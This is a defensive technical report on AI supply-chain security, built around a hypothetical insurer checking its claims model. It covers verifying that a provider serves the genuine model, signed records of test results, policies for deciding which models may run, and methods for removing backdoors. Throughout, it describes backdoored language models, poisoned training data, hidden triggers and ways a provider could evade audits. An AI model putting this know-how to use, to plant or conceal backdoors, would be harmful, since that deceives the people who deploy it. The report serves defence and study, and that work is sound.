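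*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reduces this risk by using natural requests and sending each only once. Marlow could go further by applying a test like API-TAIL to its real claims, so that Pellon would have no separate test traffic to recognise. But a one-word decision gives the test little to measure, so Marlow should also ask for a short explanation. In the API-TAIL study, detection of the main substitutes was better with replies of up to 400 tokens than with replies of up to 30.

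### Re-computing a reply

If Pellon cooperates, Marlow can check individual replies more closely. A model scores every possible next token, and a common sampling method adds a random number, generated from a seed, to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If Pellon uses a seed that Marlow knows, Marlow can run the finished reply through its own copy of the model and work out which token the method should have picked at each position.

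Karvonen and colleagues call this method Token-DiFR. It takes the highest total in Marlow's calculation and subtracts the total for the token Pellon returned. Suppose "approve" has a total of 8.2, "pay" 8.1 and "reject" 3.0. If Pellon returned "pay", the gap is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it returned "reject", the gap is 5.2.

More than 98 percent of tokens normally match exactly. Token-DiFR distinguished 4-bit versions of models from the originals almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999) using 300 tokens. Small changes were harder to detect when the provider and the verifier used different GPUs. For one model, differences between two kinds of GPU partly masked a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1. The method needs no seed when random sampling is off, so customers can already use it on open models without the provider's help.

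The provider can also send a compact fingerprint of the model's activations with each reply. *TOPLOC* (2025) does this by encoding the 128 largest activations in the final layer once every 32 tokens. The verifier runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the results. *TOPLOC* reports perfect detection of changes to the model, prompt or precision in its tests, but Karvonen and colleagues found that its single threshold did not work for subtle changes such as quantization. Their own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly using two tokens.

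Activation fingerprints show that the genuine model processed the text, but not that it generated the text. Pellon could write "approve" itself, run the genuine model over that reply and send a perfect fingerprint. Token-DiFR closes this loophole by checking the choice of each token. Both methods require the verifier to have the weights, so customers of a closed model would need the developer to give an auditor access.

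### Attested inference

Pellon could instead run the model in a TEE, with a program that hashes the weights as it loads them, so that the hardware's signed statement identifies Heron-Claims. The statement also has to cover the key that encrypts Marlow's connection, or Pellon could show Marlow a statement from one machine and answer its requests from another.

Running a model on protected hardware with attestation need not slow it much. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a throughput loss of about 1 to 3 percent on NVIDIA's B200 with a well-configured system, and 30 to 40 percent with standard software settings. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that attestation itself did not slow a protected machine with an H200 GPU. The slowdown came from the hardware's protected mode and shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. *Benchmarking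 Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) covers a 30-billion-parameter model on a single GPU.

Marlow would still have to trust the chip makers, and Pellon's staff have the physical access that the known attacks on TEEs require. Song adds that the approach limits a service to particular GPUs and does not work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

### Cryptographic proofs of a reply

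A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that binds it to one set of weights, and sends each reply with a proof that those weights produced it. Checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. For example, to check a claimed product of two large tables of numbers, a verifier can multiply both sides of the equation by the same random list of numbers and compare the results. A wrong product almost never passes this check. Proof systems apply related checks throughout the model's calculation, and a zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret.

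In 2024 a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with 13 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published in November, presented FlashProve, which handles Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. The only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. At FlashProve's rate of about 110 tokens a second, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. The same month, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presented a system that proves more about each reply but does not hide the weights:

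| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Generated tokens checked | One by default | All |
| Proof size | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
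| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two overheads are measured against different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. A Sable proof reveals some information about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the provider cut short still passes verification. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the machine-checked protocol and the running code all match.

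Both systems also require a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, because ordinary rounding is not exactly repeatable. Using this version can change the replies. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. On two Qwen3 models, scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals'.

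Spot checks take less computing time than full cryptographic proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to a record of the whole calculation and then reveals a sample of it. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof.

Song's design applies spot checks to the ordinary version of a model and hides the weights. By default, though, it tolerates errors in just under half of the computation, or wrong choices for just under half of the tokens. Reducing both limits to 10 percent would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and make proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. With the default limits, the checks still catch a provider that runs a cheaper model for a whole reply, but they miss one that alters a few words.

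### One changed answer in a million

Suppose somebody at Pellon sends letters containing a secret reference number to a backdoored model, and this changes one answer in a million. An audit of 200 random requests has a 0.02 percent chance of including one of these letters. For a 95 percent chance, Marlow would need about three million requests, more than eight years of its claims. Even then, API-TAIL would not detect the change. If honest scores follow a normal distribution, about 4,000 honest replies would have z above 3 by chance, and the audit would include only about three altered replies.

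Marlow could detect the change by re-computing every reply and checking each decision separately, since an average over hundreds of tokens could hide one altered word. But Marlow would then be running Heron-Claims itself and would hardly need Pellon. If Marlow re-computed only a random 1 percent of replies, each altered answer would have a 99 percent chance of going unchecked.

Attestation and full proofs do better because they can cover every reply. If Heron-Claims gives its decision as a single token, with random sampling off, FlashProve's default check of one token would be enough. At Sable's price of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, proving 1,000 claims a day would cost $64 a day. That price is for a model four times the size of Heron-Claims. Sable supports certain Qwen models, so somebody would first have to adapt it to Heron-Claims, and Marlow would have to accept the decisions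 made by the whole-number version of the model.

If the backdoor is in Tessel's own weights, however, Pellon is serving the right model, and Marlow would receive a valid proof that Heron-Claims had approved the fraudulent claim.

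## Attaching test results to the inventory and acting on them

By now Marlow may have a scan of the contractor's adapter, a rebuild of qmill's weights and several backdoor tests, each done on a different file or combination of files. Six months later, somebody at Marlow will need to know whether those results apply to the model on the server, and they can find out only if each result identifies the exact files it covers. The results protect Marlow only if its server refuses to load a model that lacks them.

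### What a test record should contain

A signed test result is an attestation, so it can use the same in-toto format as a training record. Marlow's record of its garage-name test might look like this:

| Field | Example value |
|---|---|
| Subject | Hash of a manifest that lists the weights (9f2c…e41b), adapter and chat template |
| Test and version | Garage-name test, version 1.3 |
| Settings | 3,000 names, 20 past claims, random sampling off |
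| Limit | Fail if any name changes more than 3 of the 20 decisions |
| Outcome | Passed; the largest change was 1 of 20 |
| Date | 12 November 2026 |
| Signed by | Marlow's model security team |

If Marlow discovers that version 1.3 skipped some garages, it can search its records for that version and repeat the test on every model that version covered. The limit matters because a looser one would let more models pass. Marlow should also keep records of failed runs. Otherwise, a tester could repeat a test that involves random sampling until the model passed and file only the last result.

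The test-result format from in-toto has fields for the overall result, the configuration, a web address, and the tests that passed, failed or raised warnings. It has no separate fields for the tool's version or the date, so Marlow would have to put them in the configuration file that the record refers to. A related format for vulnerability scans includes the scanner, how the tester ran it, the databases it used and the time of the scan, according to Xygeni's *Attestation format*.

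If the contractor supplies signed results from a backdoor test of its own adapter, Marlow should repeat the test or have an independent tester do it, because the signature does not show that the contractor ran the test properly.

### When a result goes out of date

A new adapter, template or quantization can change a model's behaviour, so earlier backdoor tests no longer apply. The manifest in the table partly solves this problem because changing any listed file changes the manifest's hash, so the old record no longer matches. Other results stay valid. For example, a scan of the adapter file still holds after Marlow edits the template.

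| What changes | What Marlow should repeat |
|---|---|
| Adapter | File scan of the new adapter; backdoor tests of the whole combination |
| Chat template or standing instructions | Comparison with Tessel's template; every test that runs the model |
| Quantization | Comparison with Tessel's original; all backdoor tests |
| Scanner or its list of known attacks | The scan, even though the model is the same |

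The inventory has to be detailed enough to show these changes. The 2026 guide from OWASP CycloneDX gives each quantized file in a repository its own identifier and explains how to list tokenizers and prompt templates. Marlow should also set an expiry date for each test result, because attackers develop new methods even when its files stay the same.

### Three pilots at Johns Hopkins

*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, November 2025) describes three successive pilots in which the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) moved from a conventional inventory to recording test results.

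The first, called Smurf, produced an inventory with 61 fields in ten categories, including training data, testing, deployment and ethics, but no field for a file hash. The team found that a completed form was not enough to understand a model's security. Many entries relied on publisher statements that nobody could verify, and filling in the form by hand took too much work to do for many models.

In the second pilot, the team tried the inventory on OPAL, APL's internal platform for language models, and filled it in for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information that Meta had not published. The team concluded that an inventory should focus on checkable facts, allow "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer, and link each question to a specific threat. It also recommended separate questions for developers, who control the training data, and for the companies that run the models.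 The main lesson was that a list of components does not show how they might combine to create a vulnerability.

The third pilot produced the AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework, which has 41 fields, many of them for the results of automated scans and tests. Eight are compulsory, 25 are recommended and eight are optional. The compulsory fields cover the model's name, identifier, version, licence and file hashes, plus three checks on whether its files are safe to load. Backdoor tests are only recommended, so a backdoored copy of Heron-Claims could have valid entries in every compulsory field.

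The team tried AIRS on a 4-bit version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The loading program accepted an intact safetensors file, blocked an unsafe PyTorch file because of its format, and rejected a weight file that the team had altered by one byte. It saved the outcomes as signed records. These are good demonstrations of checks with exact answers.

A contamination probe gave a much weaker result. It measures the probability a model assigns to a text, which may reveal whether the text was in the training data. On 30 items, its AUC was 0.646 for contaminated data and 0.512 for the control, where 0.5 is guessing. Even with 30 items in each group compared, chance alone would typically move an AUC by about 0.08. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, the probe detected half of the contaminated items, but its detection rate on the control was also high, at 27 percent, where guessing would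 give about 5 percent.

The team also tried this kind of probe on OLMo-7B-Instruct, using text from two datasets that it treated as training data and two that it did not. The scores for the two groups overlapped substantially. Nathanson and colleagues warn that such probes are "for triage and regression, not acceptance testing", meaning that a probe can help people choose which models to examine first, or show that a new version differs from the last, but people should not use it to decide whether a model is acceptable. The abstract also mentions backdoor probes, but the paper reports no results from them.

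### Room for test results in the standard formats

Nathanson and colleagues compared 26 AIRS fields with the two main inventory formats, SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6. They found counterparts for nine fields in SPDX, mostly for identity and evaluation, and for seven in CycloneDX. Neither format had dedicated fields for backdoor tests, contamination probes or the results of blocking unsafe files.

The comparison probably understates what CycloneDX could already hold. It was based on matching fields, but a general-purpose format can also store a test result as a signed claim with evidence attached. *CycloneDX v1.6 Released* (OWASP CycloneDX) lists attestations as one of that version's two main additions. *What's New in CycloneDX 1.7* (Drukarev, 2025) describes version 1.7, released in October 2025, as a modest update. The Ecma International version of the standard explicitly covers claims, attestations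 and supporting evidence.

A larger change is planned for version 2.0, which was due in autumn 2026. According to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 Coming Soon*, every finding will include the technique, the tool, the confidence level, the location of the evidence, the time and the party making the claim. One document could include findings from both a supplier and an independent auditor, even if they disagreed. Marlow could then file the contractor's test of the adapter next to its own.

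SPDX is also expanding to cover areas such as safety, services and hardware. SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) reported the first release candidate of version 3.1 in January, but listed no final release by 12 October. Until both new versions are stable, the safest choice is to keep test results as separate in-toto records and put a link to each record, along with its hash, in the inventory.

### Passing trust along dependencies

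AIRS records tests of a single model. TAIBOM, the framework by Safronov and colleagues, links signed records so that a judgement about one component can also apply to everything built from it. It has separate records for training data, training code, settings, weights and the running system, and each record refers to the components used to produce the item it describes.

If somebody found a security flaw in a library that Tessel used for training, TAIBOM's software could follow the links from the library to the training code, then to Heron-Claims and the systems that run it. The links would also show which models Tessel had trained on a particular file of letters.

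Misplaced trust also spreads along the same links. Safronov and colleagues list data poisoning among the problems TAIBOM addresses, but if somebody signed a dataset that already contained the doctored letters, the model would be trusted along with the dataset. For very large datasets, they suggest signing only a sample of the blocks, which would make a few altered letters easy to miss.

TAIBOM also has no finished procedure for withdrawing trust. If Tessel learned in October that a dataset it signed in June was poisoned, it would need a way to cancel its approval of the dataset and of every model trained on it. Safronov and colleagues leave this to future work. In the meantime, Marlow could keep its own list of revoked hashes and have its server check the list before loading a model.

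### Which checks can catch which attacks

The table applies the main checks to the files on Marlow's own server. "Yes" means the check should expose or block the attack if Marlow does it properly, which includes pinning the approved hash, rebuilding the weights exactly and comparing the templates. "Maybe" means the outcome depends on the trigger, the tool or luck.

| Attack | Hash and signature | Tessel's training record | Comparison with Tessel's original | Restricted file loading | Backdoor tests | Monitoring |
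|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| qmill swaps the file after Marlow approves it | Yes | No | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| qmill alters the weights before quantizing them | No | No | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| qmill adds a trigger to the chat template | No | No | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| The contractor hides code in a pickle adapter | No | No | No | Yes | No | Maybe |
| The contractor trains a backdoor into the adapter | No | No | No | No | Maybe | Maybe |
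| An employee adds letters after Tessel hashes its cleaned data | No | Yes | No | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| A supplier doctors the letters before anyone hashes them | No | No | No | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Tessel builds in a backdoor that checks signatures | No | Maybe | No | No | Unlikely | Maybe |

Marlow can rule out all three of qmill's attacks by quantizing Tessel's original itself and using Tessel's template. It can rule out the pickle attack by requiring a safetensors adapter. For the other attacks, Marlow depends largely on Tessel's records, backdoor tests and monitoring.

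### How two tests combine

Since no backdoor test is reliable, Marlow might run two. Suppose the first misses 12 percent of backdoored models, about the miss rate of Microsoft's scanner on fixed-output backdoors, and the second misses 30 percent. Out of 1,000 backdoored models, the first test misses 120. If the tests' mistakes are independent, the second also misses 30 percent of those 120, so 36 models, or 3.6 percent of the original 1,000, go undetected. But if the second test misses every model the first one misses, the combined miss rate is still 12 percent.

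False alarms behave differently. If the tests wrongly flag 1 and 5 percent of clean models, and Marlow investigates every model that either test flags, it will investigate nearly 6 percent of clean models. It could instead act only when both tests raise an alarm, but it would then miss more backdoors:

| Marlow acts if | Backdoors missed, independent mistakes | Backdoors missed, same weak spots | Clean models flagged, independent mistakes |
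|---|---|---|---|
| Either test raises an alarm | 3.6% | 12% | 5.95% |
| Both tests raise an alarm | 38.4% | 30% | 0.05% |

Running more tests produces more false alarms. Ten independent tests, each with a 1 percent false positive rate, would together flag almost 10 percent of clean models.

Marlow should therefore combine tests that look for different signs, such as its garage-name test and a comparison against a model derived from Heron-8B. To measure how much two tests overlap, a tester has to run both on the same backdoored models and count the models that both miss. Detection rates published separately for each test do not provide this figure.

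### Deciding what may run

An admission check turns these records into a decision. Marlow's server could require all of the following before it loads a model:

1. The hashes of the weights, adapter and template match an approved manifest.
2. Every file is in a permitted format.
3. A trusted party has signed each file.
4. Every required test has a record for this exact combination, and none has expired.
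5. No test exceeded its limit, or a named person has reviewed the alarm and approved the model.

A missing record should count as a failure, just as a missing signature does. The server can enforce the first four rules automatically because they have exact answers. The fifth needs a person because most backdoor alarms may be false. Nathanson and colleagues also advise against reducing the evidence to a single risk score, because the same weakness can matter more in one use than in another. A file with a bad backdoor test result should not get an acceptable score just because its signature is valid.

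Marlow's security team could review the evidence once and sign a summary for the server to check, so the server would not have to read every record itself. SLSA's *Verification summary* defines a format for such a summary. It names the verifier, the file and the policy the file was checked against, and gives the time and the result, PASSED or FAILED. It can also list the hashes of the records the verifier used. SLSA designed the format for software build levels, but it allows custom results, so Marlow could define one for its own model tests.

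Under the SLSA rules, a buyer must accept only specific combinations of signer and verifier, so Marlow's server should reject a summary that the contractor signed in the name of Marlow's security team. A supplier can also use a summary to keep its records confidential. Tessel could show that an auditor approved its training data without naming the broker who sold it, but Marlow would then have to trust the auditor's judgement.

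### After a failed check

The right response depends on which check failed. If a hash does not match, Marlow can download the file again in case the transfer went wrong, and reject it if the second copy also fails. If a backdoor test flags a model, Marlow should take it out of use, keep a copy as evidence and investigate. It should also search its inventories for other models with the same ancestor.

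Meanwhile, Marlow can roll back to an earlier approved version, but only if it predates the problem. Going from Heron-Claims 1.2 to 1.1 would not help if Tessel trained both on the doctored letters, or if the backdoor came from Heron-8B. If no safe version exists, Marlow's staff may have to sort the claims themselves for a while.

The remaining option is to try to remove the backdoor. More training on clean data often fails, so several research groups have tried planting a second backdoor and then removing it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) found that different triggers for the same harmful behaviour cause similar changes in a model's activations, so removing the planted backdoor might also disable the original.

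To try this on Heron-Claims, Marlow would choose an invented phrase and train the model to approve invalid claims that contain it. It would then train the model to judge such claims correctly even with the phrase present. Iwahana and colleagues compared their version with other methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they had trained to comply with harmful requests when a random string appeared:

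| Treatment | Harmful requests answered with the trigger | Quality score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 5.30 |
| Training on refusals | 58% | 5.40 |
| Removing small adapter weights | 75% | 5.49 |
| 4-bit quantization | 83% | 5.12 |
| BEEAR, an earlier removal method | 8% | 1.59 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 5.44 |

The treatment took less than nine minutes on one GPU. The quantization result suggests that qmill's conversion would not have removed a backdoor from Tessel's weights.

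However, the defender has to guess what the hidden backdoor does. When Iwahana and colleagues used a dummy backdoor that made models insult the user, the attack's success rate fell only from 80 to 62 percent on Llama and from 83 to 48 percent on Qwen. It stayed at about 83 percent on Mistral. They did not test attackers who knew about the defence. Marlow could guess that a backdoor in a claims model approves bad claims, but it might instead reject valid ones or leak customers' data.

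*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports encouraging but less complete results from 115 experiments on one 8-billion-parameter agent model. Planting the second backdoor erased about 56 percent of the original ones. In some of the other cases, the original trigger set off the defender's chosen action instead. After the researchers also removed the second backdoor, the original attack worked less than 5 percent of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

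The defender in these experiments did not know the attacker's trigger or harmful action, which seems to conflict with the failures on Llama and Mistral. The likely explanation is that all the backdoors were built alike. Each made the agent announce that it had recognised a trigger and then carry out an unwanted action, so the original and second backdoors may have used more of the same parts of the model than two unrelated attacks would.

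Backdoors were harder to remove when a model had several. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four in one model, adding another erased only about 36 percent of the originals, although removing the added one then suppressed the originals in 19 of 21 cases. In one model that no longer showed the backdoor behaviour, they still found internal traces of the trigger, and it is unclear whether later training could bring the behaviour back.

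In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), a study of models that find documents for AI agents, the method removed the defender's own backdoor but not the attacker's. Training on 27,500 clean examples for up to 30 passes did not help either. Search quality was still 23 to 30 points lower on queries that contained the trigger.

Removing a backdoor is more promising once somebody has found the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a method that locates the trigger and uses it to retrain the model on 512 clean prompts. Average attack success fell from 95 to 1 percent across twelve groups of tests, with almost no loss of quality. Masked diffusion models fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right, so the result may not carry over to Heron-Claims. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) presents a method for ordinary language models, but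 it assumes that the defender already knows the trigger.

Knowing the trigger also lets Marlow check whether the repair worked. The researchers could measure success because they had planted the backdoors, but a company with only a suspicious test score cannot tell whether a repair removed the backdoor. Any repair also changes the weights, so Marlow would have to repeat the backdoor tests and sign new records. Unless it has found the trigger, Marlow would do better to reject Heron-Claims and fine-tune Heron-8B on letters from its own archive, after checking that the archive contains no fraudulent claims marked as valid.
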